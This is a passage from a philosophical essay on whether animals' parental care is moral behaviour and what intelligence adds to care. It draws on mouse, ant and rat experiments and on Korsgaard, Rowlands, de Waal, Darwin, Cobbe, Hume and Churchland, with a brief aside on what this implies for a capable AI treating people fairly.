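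Jamieson and Kohl report that food deprivation can lead virgin female mice to neglect or attack pups, because neurons that drive hunger inhibit cells in the preoptic area.

### Inherited differences between species

Crosses between mouse species that parent differently show that genes affect how much care a mouse gives. Old-field mice are monogamous, and fathers do about as much for the pups as mothers do. Their close relatives, deer mice, mate with several partners, and the fathers do little. Bendesky, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *The genetic basis of parental care evolution in monogamous mice*, first checked whether the young learn these habits from the parents who raise them. They swapped newborn pups between the species and tested them when they had pups of their own. With few exceptions, the swapped mice parented like their own species rather than their foster parents. Deer-mouse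 males raised by old-field mice even licked and retrieved their pups somewhat less than other deer-mouse males.

The team then crossed the two species and bred the hybrids with one another, so that each animal in the second generation carried a different mixture of the two species' DNA. The researchers measured how 769 of these animals treated their own pups, and looked for stretches of DNA where inheriting one species' version was associated with more or less care. They found 12 such regions, eight of which had different effects in males and females. One region affected how much fathers huddled over, licked and retrieved their pups, while others affected only nest-building.

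A region like this can contain hundreds of genes. The region with the largest effect, which was on nest-building, contained 498. Among them, the gene for the hormone vasopressin stood out because it was 2.8 times as active in the hypothalamus of deer mice, which build poorer nests than old-field mice. When the researchers injected vasopressin into the brains of old-field parents, the parents built worse nests but huddled, licked and retrieved their pups as before. This makes vasopressin a strong candidate for part of the difference in nest-building, but researchers haven't identified a gene for care in each of the 12 regions.

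A follow-up, *Cellular evolution of the hypothalamic preoptic area of behaviorally divergent deer mice*, found four types of preoptic cell that are more common in one species than in the other. Three of them have clear links to parenting, including cells that make vasopressin, oxytocin or galanin. Neither study compared the two species' intelligence, so we can't rule out a difference. But some of these regions affect a mouse's nest building without affecting its licking, and it would be odd if greater intelligence did that.

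### Care that responds to cues

Natural selection can produce care without understanding by tying an action to a cue that usually accompanies a needy offspring, such as a shape, a smell or a call. The parent may then respond to the cue even when no offspring needs care.

The classic example is how a greylag goose retrieves an egg that has rolled out of her nest, which Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, two founders of the study of animal behaviour, described in 1938. She hooks her bill over the egg and draws it back towards her, making small sideways movements to keep it from slipping away. If someone removes the egg once she has started, she often keeps drawing her bill back to the nest, but the sideways movements stop. They therefore depend on the egg being there, while the drawing motion can continue without it. Geese also roll in objects that only roughly resemble eggs.

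Cuckoos exploit this kind of response. In experiments in the 1990s, Nicholas Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble found that a single cuckoo chick begs so rapidly that it sounds like a whole brood of reed warblers. When the researchers put a lone blackbird or song thrush chick of similar size in a reed warbler's nest, the warblers brought it less food than they bring a cuckoo chick. When a loudspeaker beside the nest played a cuckoo's begging calls, the warblers brought more. Reed warblers often throw out eggs that look wrong, but they go on feeding a chick that looks nothing like their own.

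The goose continues an action that no longer has any purpose, while the warbler wrongly treats the chick as its own but does help a chick that really is hungry. The cuckoo's success shows that the warbler's care doesn't depend on knowing which young are its own. It doesn't prove that the warbler feels nothing for the chick, any more than giving money to a convincing impostor proves that someone doesn't care about people in need.

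Mice can make similar mistakes when researchers intervene directly in the brain. Kohl reports that stimulating one group of preoptic cells makes mice retrieve even rubber pups. *Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting* describes an experiment in which researchers used a drug to activate cells that feed into the care circuit. In mothers, the share of care-related preoptic cells that became active rose from 7.7% to 48.1%, although no pup was present.

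Mice usually rely on more than one cue, however. Jamieson and Kohl note that depriving a mother of one sense has little effect on her care, while disrupting two or more senses impairs it badly. They also describe a pathway from the galanin cells that responds to live pups and their smell, but not to recorded calls or pup-like objects.

#### The wasp that kept checking her burrow

The best-known story of mindless parental care is about a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*, which stocks her burrow with paralysed crickets for her larvae to eat. She drags a cricket to the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance while the wasp was inside. She came out, dragged it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again. Fabre repeated this some forty times, and she inspected the burrow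 every time. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such behaviour, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the wasp as an example of a creature that looks intelligent until someone interferes with its routine.

In *The Sphex Story* (2013), the philosopher Fred Keijzer objected that people keep retelling the story but leave out what Fabre reported next. When Fabre repeated the experiment at another colony, the wasps stopped inspecting after two or three repetitions and dragged the cricket straight in. Later experiments also gave mixed results, so endless repetition is not the standard behaviour of these wasps. This is a good reason not to use the story as proof that insects are automata. Fabre's first wasp still shows that a parental routine can repeat to no purpose, though other wasps could evidently break out of it.

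### Where learning and planning come in

Mice need very little learning to start caring for pups. Young laboratory mice begin looking after smaller pups abruptly, between 14 and 15 days of age, whatever their earlier social experience, according to a preprint that Jamieson and Kohl cite. But experience can change care a great deal. Virgin females that spend several days with pups become reliable carers, even without hormones from the ovaries or the pituitary gland. They also learn to retrieve pups faster if they live with an experienced mother, partly by watching her and partly because she herds the virgin females towards the nest.

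Experience with pups can keep virgin females from turning against them. Autry and colleagues found this while designing their experiment. If a virgin female had her first session without the light, she looked after the pups, and stimulating her urocortin-3 cells no longer put her off in later sessions. The team therefore had to begin every female's tests with the light on. Food deprivation also does not make virgin females attack if they are already used to pups.

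The cortex, the outer part of the brain, also contributes to parental care. In rats, disrupting the medial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and flexible behaviour, makes mothers worse at ordering actions such as retrieving pups and nesting. In mice, a pathway from the same area to the preoptic area seems to matter when there is danger. A mouse without pups normally flees from a threat, but a mother will run towards an exposed pup and carry it to safety.

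## Whether caring for offspring counts as moral behaviour

Step 2 of the argument is that protecting the young is moral behaviour. Whether that is true depends partly on the parent's motive. In *Morality and Rationality*, a debate between two scholars, Willows imagines someone who runs into a burning building to save a child. He is a hero if he does it for the child's sake, but self-serving if he does it because television cameras are outside and he is running for office, even though the child is just as safe. Philosophers disagree about which motives are moral and whether any animal has them.

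### Stepping back from a motive

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks that only humans have moral motives. In her view, an animal acting on instinct is aware of something as frightening, and so avoids it. A human is also aware of being frightened and of wanting to run away, and can therefore ask whether running away is right. Korsgaard sees the essence of morality as the ability to judge what we ought to do and to act on that judgement. She says altruism isn't enough, because if it were, "the ants and bees would be our moral heroes".

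Rowlands (2012) reconstructs the reasoning behind this requirement in *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, a Spanish summary of his book on the subject. If an animal can't examine its own motives, it can't control them, because it can't choose to follow one and resist another. Kant held that "ought" implies "can", so it makes no sense to say that an animal ought to resist a motive it can't resist. But moral motives are the kind that we ought to follow or resist. On this reasoning, an animal's concern for its young isn't a moral motive, because the animal has no more control over it than over hunger.

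This seems to be a very demanding standard. People who leap into a river to save a stranger often say they didn't stop to think, and toddlers comfort each other long before they can examine their motives. Willows replies to the first case that morality requires only the capacity to reason, which someone who acts on impulse still has. Toddlers are a harder case for the Kantian, who has to say that their kindness is not yet moral.

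### Rowlands's case against the reflection requirement

Rowlands starts by separating what motivates someone to act from whether they deserve credit for it. Suppose, he says, that his wife has secretly hypnotised him so that he longs to mop the floor whenever she says "Rosebud". He mops because he really wants to, but nobody should praise him for it. He thinks an animal can likewise act from moral motives without deserving praise.

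Rowlands also needs to explain how an emotion can be moral if the animal has no moral concepts. In his example, Smith is indignant because he thinks Jones snubbed him. His indignation is misplaced if Jones didn't snub him, or if Smith behaved so badly that he deserved it. It is appropriate only if Jones was wrong to snub him, which is a moral claim. Rowlands calls an emotion morally laden if it is misplaced unless some moral claim is true. Compassion would qualify, because it is misplaced unless the other creature's suffering is bad, but the one who feels it doesn't have to be able to think that the suffering is bad.

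Rowlands challenges the reflection requirement itself by imagining a man called Myshkin, after the prince in Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*. Myshkin hates to see suffering, delights in other people's happiness, and acts accordingly, but he cannot ask whether his feelings or actions are right. A Kantian will say that his motives only look moral.

Rowlands then adds a second man, Marlow, who examines feelings and actions carefully and almost always reaches the correct moral conclusion. Marlow considers each situation Myshkin faces and concludes that Myshkin's feelings and actions are right. Myshkin therefore has good reasons for what he does, although he doesn't know them. The Kantian can reply that Myshkin is right only by luck.

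Rowlands removes the luck by supposing that an unconscious mechanism in Myshkin's mind works through those reasons and produces the right feelings as reliably as Marlow's deliberation would. The only difference then is that Marlow is aware of his reasons. If Marlow's motives are moral and Myshkin's aren't, Marlow's control must come from this awareness.

Rowlands argues that reflection can't explain how Marlow controls his motives. When Marlow judges a motive, the judgement is another state of his mind, and we can ask whether he controls that. If he doesn't, he is at the mercy of his judgements just as Myshkin is at the mercy of his feelings. If he controls it by making a further judgement, the same question arises about that one. The Kantian has therefore lost the main reason for requiring reflection.

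The argument is good against the claim that reflection makes an impulse a moral motive. But it relies on Myshkin's feelings being nearly always right, and no known animal is like that. When someone's feelings are wrong, reflection often helps. A mother who notices that she is furious with another child only because he beat her son in a race can calm down. Myshkin could not do this if his mechanism failed. Rowlands can accept this, because he claims only that a moral subject is sometimes moved by moral considerations.

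Rowlands also leaves open whether any real animal is moral. His main example is an elephant called Grace, who tried to lift Eleanor, the dying matriarch of another family, and stayed with her for an hour as night fell. Rowlands argues that Grace could have acted from compassion, and leaves it to scientists to find out whether she did. In *Can Animals Be Moral?*, a review of his book, Pierce finds it odd that a book on this question contains so little about animals.

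The philosopher Susana Monsó applies a similar idea to a much simpler mechanism than Myshkin's. Many animals seem to catch distress from each other, as people do. If a rat catches a drowning companion's distress, and this makes it want to help, then the rat is helping because its companion is distressed. The companion's distress is bad, so the rat is responding to something that matters morally, even though it has no concept of badness.

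### Moral subjects and moral agents

Rowlands calls some animals moral subjects but not moral agents because he does not want to bring back the medieval practice of putting animals on trial, which he calls silly in IAI's *Animal Morality*. Several critics doubt that he can distinguish moral subjects from moral agents.

Ring argues in *The Moral Agency of Animals* that the animals Rowlands describes respond to moral reasons but do not act for them. Ring also thinks Rowlands makes responsibility too demanding by confusing it with moral autonomy, an ideal that only some humans can aim at. Others discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy start from the idea that praise and blame are responses to good or ill will. On this view, Grace showed good will if she helped Eleanor out of concern, and Duane, the chimpanzee who beat a female to death, showed ill will if he cared nothing for her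 welfare. It is then hard to see why we shouldn't praise Grace and blame Duane. Blaming Duane wouldn't require us to punish him, just as blaming a government for mistreating its people doesn't require us to invade the country.

This objection doesn't help those who deny that animals are moral, because if moral subjects are also moral agents, then animals that act from concern are more fully moral than Rowlands says. A critic could instead argue that blaming animals is absurd, so they must lack moral motives too. But most people think a two-year-old who gives her teddy to a crying friend is being kind, and wouldn't hold her responsible if she had kept it. That makes it plausible that someone can have a moral motive before they are responsible for what they do, even if the boundary is blurred.

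### Sympathy as raw material, and care as the heart of morality

The primatologist Frans de Waal took a middle position. He collected many examples of apes helping each other. At Arnhem Zoo, a chimpanzee called Krom failed to get a tyre full of water off a climbing frame. Her nephew Jakie removed it and set it upright in front of her, apparently because he understood what she wanted. But de Waal wrote that he was reluctant to call a chimpanzee a "moral being", because there is little evidence that animals judge actions that don't affect them. Like Mary Midgley, he saw animal sympathy as raw material for morality.

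In one experiment, captive chimpanzees looked longer at videos of chimpanzees killing an infant than at videos of adults hunting monkeys or fighting each other. This could mean that they have a norm against harming infants, or only that they found the killing more surprising.

Care ethicists are the philosophers most likely to accept step 2. They think morality is centrally about meeting the needs of particular people, and they trace its origins to family bonds and parental care, so they see a mother feeding her child as a model of moral conduct. But Virginia Held, a leading care ethicist, says that feelings "need to be reflected on and educated" before they count as moral. Birte Wrage disagrees. Reflection helps carers correct care that has gone wrong, but Wrage argues that an animal can have moral attitudes without being able to correct those attitudes. Wrage and colleagues also argue that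 African elephants live by the values of *ubuntu*, an African philosophy of community, because they look after infants together, help vulnerable members of the group, and follow their elders without being forced to.

### Ants that free their nestmates

In *Ants, Cataglyphis cursor, Use Precisely Directed Rescue Behavior to Free Entrapped Relatives* (2009), Nowbahari, Scohier and colleagues tied an ant to a piece of paper with nylon thread, partly buried it in sand, and put five ants from one colony beside it for seven minutes. When the trapped ant was an active nestmate, in all nine tests some of the five tried to free it. They dug, carried sand away, pulled at its legs, and bit the thread. In 45 other tests, the researchers used an ant from another colony, an ant of another species, a young cricket, a nestmate too cold to move, or an empty snare. The ants made no rescue attempts in these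 tests. They threatened the outsiders, and sometimes bit them or sprayed them with acid.

Biting the thread is the most impressive part of the rescue, because the ants ignored the thread when no nestmate was caught in it. A chemical alarm might make ants dig or pull, but Nowbahari and colleagues find it hard to see how it could guide them to the thread. *Do They Know What They Are Doing?* also says that rescuing ants seem able to identify exactly what is holding the victim.

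Other findings make rescue look more mechanical. Miler and Turza (2021) report in *O Sister, Where Art Thou?* that in one fire ant species, carbon dioxide from the buried ant is the main trigger for others to dig. Two species of *Formica* ants try to save nestmates from antlions, insect larvae that catch ants in sand pits, while a third species living in the same places does not. Ants also made less effort to rescue nestmates whose lives researchers had shortened with carbon dioxide. The obvious explanation is kin selection, since nestmates are usually close relatives. *Transcriptional predictors of rescue behaviour in ants* calls rescue a good example of kin selection and says biologists have found rescue in 25 species.

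Korsgaard would say that these ants aren't moral, however precisely they bite. In the same debate as Willows, Marcus Baynes-Rock replies that her remark about ants and bees is circular, because moral insects seem absurd only to someone who already assumes that morality requires reason. But we also don't know whether ants feel any concern, and the rescue experiments don't show whether they feel any emotion, which is another reason to doubt that they are moral. This matters for Rowlands too. A sprinkler system reliably detects fire and puts it out, and nobody thinks it acts for moral reasons. If Rowlands wants to exclude sprinklers, he has to require more than reliable responses to danger, and his account has to rely largely on emotion.

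### Rats that release a soaked companion

Rats are more likely to feel something for each other. Sato, Tan and colleagues (2015), in *Rats demonstrate helping behavior toward a soaked conspecific*, put one rat in a shallow pool, which rats dislike, and its cagemate on dry ground behind a door that only the dry rat could open. Over 12 daily sessions, nine of ten dry rats learned to let their cagemates out, and they got faster as the sessions went on. When the researchers swapped the roles, the rats that had been in the pool took less time to learn to open the door than their cagemates had. They may have remembered what being soaked was like, but they had also been able to watch their cagemates open the door.

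In a second experiment, both rats were dry, and only one of eight ever opened the door. It seems the rats weren't simply looking for company. In a third, rats could choose between a door to a soaked cagemate and a door to chocolate cereal. Those that had learned to open doors by freeing a cagemate went to the cagemate first in 78% of trials, compared with 48% for those that had learned by getting food. There were only five rats in each group, and none had gone without food, so they weren't giving up much.

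Schwartz, Silberberg and colleagues (2017) challenged this interpretation. In their maze, rats could release either a wet rat or a dry one, and they preferred to release the wet one. This looks like sympathy, since either rat would provide company, but five further experiments led the team to conclude that the rats instead wanted contact with the released rat and the chance to be near a pool of water. This could be consistent with Sato's finding that rats avoid water, because a rat might like being near a pool even if it hates being in it.

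A similar dispute surrounds an earlier test, in which a rat can free a cagemate from a tube. According to Science News' *He’s no rat, he’s my brother*, 23 of 30 rats learned to open an occupied tube, while only five of 40 learned to open an empty one. *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* found that rats on an anti-anxiety drug still opened a container to get chocolate but failed to free a trapped rat, which suggests that helpers normally act because they are upset. But *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* found that rats with practice at freeing a companion kept opening the box when it was empty. *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests* suggests that rats may enjoy entering the tube, in which case there was no distress to relieve.

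Even if rats help because another rat's distress upsets them, they might only want to stop feeling upset. The psychologist Matthew Campbell told Science News that when a rat opens the door, the other rat's distress goes away and so does the helper's own. The same doubt applies to a rhesus monkey, described in IAI's *Can animals be moral*, that went without food for twelve days because taking it would have given another monkey an electric shock. Researchers could test this by giving the helper an easy way to leave. A rat that only wanted to feel better would go, while one concerned for its companion should stay and help.

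In *Animal empathy reconsidered*, Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026) reject both extremes. They rate rats at 3.2 for flexible behaviour and 2.4 for social coordination, compared with 4 for humans, but only 0.4 for understanding what others think and want. They conclude that rats have a form of empathy, mostly based on noticing feelings and simple situations. If they are right, rats may be moral subjects in Rowlands's sense and have some of what de Waal considers the raw material of morality, but they fall far short of Korsgaard's standard.

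None of these rats was looking after its young, but *The Developmental Origins of the Social Brain* suggests that empathy may have evolved from parents' sensitivity to the distress of their offspring. If so, some parents probably feel concern, though any particular parent might only be responding to a smell or a call.

### A gorilla and a child

When a three-year-old boy fell into the gorilla enclosure at Brookfield Zoo in Illinois, a female called Binti Jua cradled the unconscious boy and kept the other gorillas away until keepers could reach him. The American Legion, a veterans' organisation, gave her a medal.

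Giving Binti Jua the medal treats her as a moral agent, which is more than Rowlands would claim. He could say she acted for a moral reason if the boy's plight moved her. De Waal would see sympathy without moral judgement, and Korsgaard would say she was admirable in some way, but not morally. A care ethicist might point out that she did just what a good carer does. The boy's small, limp body may also have triggered her maternal behaviour, in which case she might have done the same with a doll. Either way, her help wasn't limited to her own young, or even to her own species.

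### Parents that kill or abandon their young

Burying beetles feed their larvae and also eat some of them. Giant pandas often have twins, but in the wild the mother usually raises only one and leaves the other to die. Such behaviour is a problem for the view that parental care is moral simply because of what it achieves. If a beetle kills three larvae and the rest grow larger as a result, the killing counts as parental care in the biological sense, and by step 2 it would also be moral behaviour.

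A natural and reasonable response is that feeding is moral when it comes from concern, and that killing does not come from concern. But then we can't count the beetle's feeding as moral without evidence about its motives.

The panda is a harder case for Rowlands and Monsó. They say that an animal's feelings can respond to the badness of another creature's distress. But the abandoned cub is in distress too, and its mother does nothing. Perhaps she responds to something narrower, such as the needs of the cub she is already holding. Rowlands could reply that people often ignore suffering as well, and that we don't conclude their compassion is never genuine.

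On Korsgaard's view, the panda does nothing wrong, because it can't ask whether it ought to leave the cub. A human mother who could feed only one of her twins in a famine might make the same choice, but we would think about her differently, because she would know what she was doing to the other child and could look for another way. A care ethicist would also ask whether she had recognised the needs of both children. De Waal's position explains the case most easily, since the raw material of morality can be incomplete. Morality could build on a tendency to care for one cub, but that tendency doesn't settle what the mother owes to the other.

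### Is parental care too partial to be moral?

Parents usually favour their own young, and morality is often supposed to be impartial. Adam Smith thought sympathy becomes moral judgement only when we try to feel as an impartial observer would. David Hume thought we have to correct for our attachment to people close to us. Animals tend to be partial even when they help others that aren't their offspring. The ants attacked strangers, and rats free familiar companions more readily than unfamiliar ones, according to *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)*.

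Partiality alone can't disqualify parental care as moral behaviour, because we expect human parents to be partial too. A father who fed the neighbours' children and let his own go hungry would be a bad father. Parental partiality can even be defended impartially, on the grounds that children in general do better when each has someone especially devoted to them.

But we also expect parents to accept limits. A father may spend his savings on medicine for his daughter, but he may not steal medicine from another sick child. To accept that limit, he has to give some weight to the other child's needs. Animal parents often show no sign of giving weight to the needs of others' young. A burying beetle that takes over a carcass may kill the brood already on it, and then feed its own larvae attentively. Elephants guard calves that aren't their own, but many of those calves are relatives. The cases of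 Grace and Binti Jua are better evidence of concern for outsiders, and in neither case was the animal looking after her own young.

Parental care may count as moral behaviour, but it covers only part of morality. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt lists several foundations of human morality, including care, fairness, loyalty, respect for authority and purity. Some animals may have the beginnings of fairness too. In one experiment, capuchin monkeys became less willing to take part when they got cucumber while a partner got a grape. This reaction isn't parental care, though it may not show a sense of fairness either, since the monkeys may only have been disappointed in the experimenter.

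### A dilemma for step 2

Whether step 2 is true therefore depends on how we define morality, and each definition causes trouble elsewhere in the argument.

If any behaviour that protects others counts as moral, then step 2 is true of both beetles and elephants. But morality in this sense need not include duty, fairness or concern for strangers, and a creature could have it while killing its neighbours' young. So even if the beetle shows that morality in this sense needs little intelligence, we learn little from it about whether a very capable AI would treat people fairly.

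If we adopt Korsgaard's definition instead, step 2 is false, because neither the beetle nor the elephant can ask whether it ought to protect its young. Their parental care then wouldn't show that morality is independent of intelligence, and morality would depend on at least one sophisticated mental ability, as Kant thought.

The argument is strongest under a definition like Rowlands's, on which an animal behaves morally when it acts out of concern for another. Step 2 is then probably true of some parents. But we have no good reason to think the beetle acts out of concern, so the evidence now covers far less than the whole range of animal intelligence. The range may still be fairly wide, because elephants are much more intelligent than rats. If both can act out of concern, then being moved by another's distress doesn't require an elephant's intelligence, although knowing how to help may require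 much more intelligence than being moved does.

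## What intelligence adds to care

If a rat can be moved by another animal's distress, then concern for others needs fairly little intelligence. Human morality includes much more. People keep promises, feel guilty about things they did years ago, and send money to strangers abroad. The biologist Francisco Ayala saw human morality as a by-product of intellect. Darwin thought a conscience appears when an animal that already has social instincts becomes intelligent enough. Hume and, more recently, the philosopher Patricia Churchland held that attachment to others supplies the motive for morality and that learning extends it.

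### Morality as a by-product of intellect

*The Difference of Being Human* (Ayala, 2010) argues that humans judge actions right or wrong because they have three abilities that all come from high intelligence.

The first is the ability to foresee the consequences of one's actions. Pulling a trigger is wicked only if the person can anticipate that the bullet will hit someone. Ayala connects foresight with toolmaking, since anyone who makes a knife has to picture the cutting in advance. Once our ancestors walked upright with their hands free, natural selection favoured those better at making and using tools, and foresight improved as a result.

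The second is the ability to make value judgements, which means seeing one outcome as more desirable than another. Ayala thinks this requires abstract thought, because people have to see things as members of general classes before they can compare them. The third is the ability to choose between courses of action. Digestion is neither right nor wrong, because nobody can choose whether to digest a meal.

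On this view, natural selection favoured intelligence, and morality came with it. Ayala calls morality an exaptation, a feature that evolved for one purpose and later served another. Feathers, for example, seem to have kept animals warm before birds used them to fly. He thinks no other living species has the three abilities, so he denies that animals have even the beginnings of morality. Intelligence grew gradually, but he thinks morality appeared only when intelligence reached a threshold, as water boils only when it reaches a certain temperature.

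The three abilities are a good account of what makes someone responsible for an action, but they don't explain why anyone behaves well. A hired killer can have all three. He can foresee the victim's death, value the fee more highly than the victim's life, and choose to take the job. Abstract thought lets him compare the outcomes, but it doesn't determine which he prefers.

Ayala would accept part of this. He says that the moral sense consists of judging actions, not of doing good ones, and that the standards people judge by come mostly from culture. But he also defines moral behaviour as taking into account "in a sympathetic way" how one's actions affect others, and sympathy isn't among his three conditions. He tries to fill this gap by attributing human empathy to intelligence too, because intelligence lets us understand what harms and benefits other people. But a torturer also needs to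 understand what hurts people, so this understanding doesn't guarantee sympathy. Ayala also notes that other animals seem to have the beginnings of empathy, so empathy can't depend entirely on human intelligence.

Ayala also discusses a rival theory that moral emotions evolved together with culture. In this theory, early groups differed in how much loyalty and sympathy their customs encouraged. Customs that encouraged these feelings favoured people whose genes disposed them to such feelings, and the feelings then made more demanding customs possible. Ayala objects that this process should have produced nearly the same moral code everywhere, while actual codes vary enormously. This objection seems weak, because he compares morality to language. People inherit the capacity for language but learn different languages, and they could likewise inherit sympathy and shame but learn different codes.

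### What Darwin wrote in 1871 and 1874

Ayala presents Darwin as holding much the same view. In the 1871 edition of *The Descent of Man*, which Ayala quotes, Darwin says that any animal "endowed with well-marked social instincts" would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as well developed as ours. Ayala takes Darwin to mean that conscience is a necessary consequence of high intellectual powers.

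This leaves out half of Darwin's condition. Darwin claimed that social instincts and intellect together produce a conscience, and it doesn't follow that intellect alone would. Similarly, striking a match causes an explosion in a room full of gas, but not in most rooms. Ayala could reply that our ancestors already had social instincts, so they needed only a rise in intellect. That may be true of human history, but it doesn't tell us whether intellect would produce a conscience in a creature without social instincts.

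In the second edition of *The Descent of Man* (1874), Darwin added the words "the parental and filial affections being here included" after "social instincts". Filial affections are a child's attachment to its parents. He had already suggested in the 1871 edition that animals' pleasure in company is probably an extension of these affections. In 1874 he added a reason, that the social instinct seems to develop when the young stay with their parents for a long time. He also wrote that spiders, some earwigs and even starfish have parental affection, "or some feeling which replaces it".

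Hale (2021) argues in *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics* that parental affection was central to Darwin's purpose. Most of the writers Darwin had read traced moral feeling to reason, and often to self-interest. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently, had recently decided that it could not explain human morality. If morality grew out of something like a mother's love, Darwin could trace it back to other animals and also deny that it was fundamentally selfish. Hale notes that Darwin still gave reason a part in morality's later development.

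The added words don't make parental affection enough on its own, because Darwin's explanation of conscience also requires companions whose opinion matters to the animal. He thought that lions and tigers feel sympathy for their own young but for no other animal. A tigress as clever as a person would still live alone with her cubs and have no such companions.

### How an instinct becomes a conscience

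Darwin's explanation has four steps. The first is the social instincts themselves, which extend only to an animal's own group.

The second step is memory and reflection. An animal with an active mind can't help remembering what it has done. Hunger, fear and anger are strong but brief, and hard to recall vividly, while the social instincts are always present. A man who stole food when he was hungry will remember the theft after the hunger has gone, when he still feels sympathy for the owner. He then feels that he gave in to the wrong impulse and resolves to act differently.

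Darwin's best illustration is that swallows and house martins sometimes migrate in late autumn while they still have chicks in the nest. An observer who checked 36 nests at that time of year found dead chicks in 12. Darwin suggests that the mother's instinct to care is probably stronger than her urge to migrate while she is feeding her chicks, but the urge to migrate goes on all day, and she leaves when the chicks are out of sight. If her mind were active enough to keep picturing them dying of cold and hunger, he writes, she would feel "an agony of remorse" when she reached the south.

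The swallow has been feeding the chicks for weeks, so she does care about them, but she can't keep them in mind when she can't see or hear them. Intelligence would add this important ability to her care without replacing it.

The third step is language. Once members of a group can say how they want each other to behave, common opinion becomes the main guide to conduct. But Darwin thought people mind what others think of them only because they have sympathy, so this step also depends on the social instincts. The last step is habit, which strengthens both sympathy and obedience to the group. Darwin thought such habits might be inherited, which biologists no longer believe.

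Darwin defined a moral being as one that can compare its past and future actions or motives, and approve or disapprove of them. This is close to Korsgaard's requirement of reflection. Darwin saw no reason to think other animals could meet it, so he would have rejected step 2 of the argument from parental care, that protecting the young is moral behaviour. In a letter of 1874, quoted by the Darwin Correspondence Project, he wrote that animal mothers are under a kind of obligation to protect their offspring, but that nobody would call it a moral one. He asked whether the obligation wouldn't stay largely instinctive even after the animal began to judge its own conduct. In another letter, he said he had called intellect the "secondary basis of conscience" because it developed later than the social instincts.

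Frances Power Cobbe, a religious writer who knew Darwin, thought he had misunderstood guilt. In her 1871 essay *Darwinism in Morals*, she said that after we wrong someone, we usually dislike them more at first, then become uneasy and apologise, and only then feel kindly towards them again. If she is right, guilt can't start with returning sympathy. She also imagined two men who each lose a friend in an accident at sea. One causes his friend's death while trying to save him, and the other lets his friend drown out of jealousy. She thought only the second man would feel remorse.

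Darwin has a fairly good answer to the second point, because only the jealous man remembers giving in to a selfish impulse. The first point is harder to answer. He admits in a note to the 1874 edition that hatred also seems to last, and that an early human would probably have felt guilty for not taking revenge on an enemy.

### Bees that think murder is a duty

Darwin thought that intelligent social animals could develop moralities different from ours. Worker bees kill their brothers, the drones, and queens kill their fertile daughters. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their daughters. He thought an intelligent bee would still have a conscience, because it would feel some of its instincts as more lasting than others. A worker that spared a drone on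 a passing impulse would presumably feel guilty afterwards.

In this example, intellect and social instincts together guarantee that the bee has a conscience, but the instincts determine what the conscience demands.

Cobbe called this the saddest of Darwin's doctrines. She accepted that duties depend on circumstances, so there would be no duty to feed the hungry in a world where nobody needed food. She compared morality to geometry, in which the theorems about triangles never change, although we have to measure a field to find out whether they apply to it. But she thought no change of circumstances could make killing one's brothers benevolent, so the bees must have reversed the principle itself. She argued that if a conscience can approve of anything, right and wrong are only in our minds.

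She also doubted that such a reversal had ever happened. Many peoples had killed infants or the old because it was useful, she wrote, but she knew of none that had come to regard it as a sacred duty. Darwin gives an apparent counterexample. A magistrate in Western Australia reported that a man whose wife had died of disease felt bound to kill a woman from a distant tribe. When the magistrate threatened him with prison, the man stayed, but grew thin and said he couldn't rest or eat. He later disappeared for over a year and came back healthy, and his other wife said he had done the killing. The story is second-hand and comes from a colonial official, so it is weak evidence, but it describes the kind of conscience Cobbe thought impossible.

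The philosopher Henry Sidgwick suggested that "a superior bee" would find a milder way to control the population. He assumed that intelligence can correct instinct. Darwin replied that people have often dealt with the same problem by killing baby girls, so he doubted the bees would do any better.

Darwin and Cobbe were partly answering different questions. Darwin was explaining how a bee could come to feel that it ought to kill, which is a question about descriptive morality. Cobbe wanted to know whether the bee would be right, which is a question about normative morality. If both were correct, an intelligent creature with a sincere conscience could still do terrible things, and we would need to know its social instincts before we could trust it.

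### Attachment as the source of the motive

Hume thought we use reason to work out what will happen and what is useful, but need feelings to prefer one result to another. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he asks whether anyone would step on a stranger's gouty toes as willingly as on the pavement. We can work out by reason that this would hurt the stranger, but we hold back because we don't want to hurt him.

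Hume still gave reason a large role in moral judgment. He pointed out that people naturally praise giving money to beggars, but may think less of it if they come to believe that it encourages idleness. The same concern for the poor then leads them to approve of different things because their belief about the consequences has changed.

Churchland gives a biological version of this view in *Braintrust* (2011). Every animal has brain systems that make it look after itself. In mammals, she argues, these systems expanded to cover helpless young, so that a mother is distressed when her offspring are cold or missing and feels better when they are close and safe. In some species, including ours, the attachment also extends to mates, relatives and friends. People then learn the customs of their group through imitation, trial and error, and the approval of others, and work out new customs to solve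 shared problems.

Churchland gives the hormone oxytocin a large role in attachment. This may be too simple, because female mice without oxytocin still care for their pups almost normally in most conditions. But her main claim, that attachment supplies the motive, could be true whichever chemicals are involved.

Churchland mostly agrees with Darwin, who also thought that the motive came first and intellect later. They differ mainly over when to call the result morality. Churchland sees more continuity between humans and other social mammals, while Darwin reserved the term for beings that can judge their own conduct.

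Any account of morality that starts with attachment has to explain why people care about those they aren't attached to. A mother bear's devotion to her cubs makes her more dangerous to everyone else. If human morality grew out of parental care, something must have extended that care beyond the family.

### From one's own children to other people's

The psychologist Stephanie Preston thinks parental care partly explains why people help strangers. Her *The Origins of Altruism in Offspring Care* (2013) compares a person who rushes to help a stranger with a mother rat that retrieves a pup. A rat will retrieve pups that aren't her own, because she responds to a small, helpless creature in distress regardless of who its parents are. Preston argues that people have inherited a similar response. It should be strongest when the victim is vulnerable, visibly distressed, and in need of immediate help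 that the onlooker knows how to give.

This would explain why someone may jump into a river to save a child without stopping to think, but do nothing about a neighbour's long illness. It also means that concern for strangers could begin as parental care that extends beyond one's own young, much as a reed warbler feeds a cuckoo chick because the chick begs like a hungry brood. Helping in this way doesn't require reasoning, though a rescuer who can reason will help more effectively.

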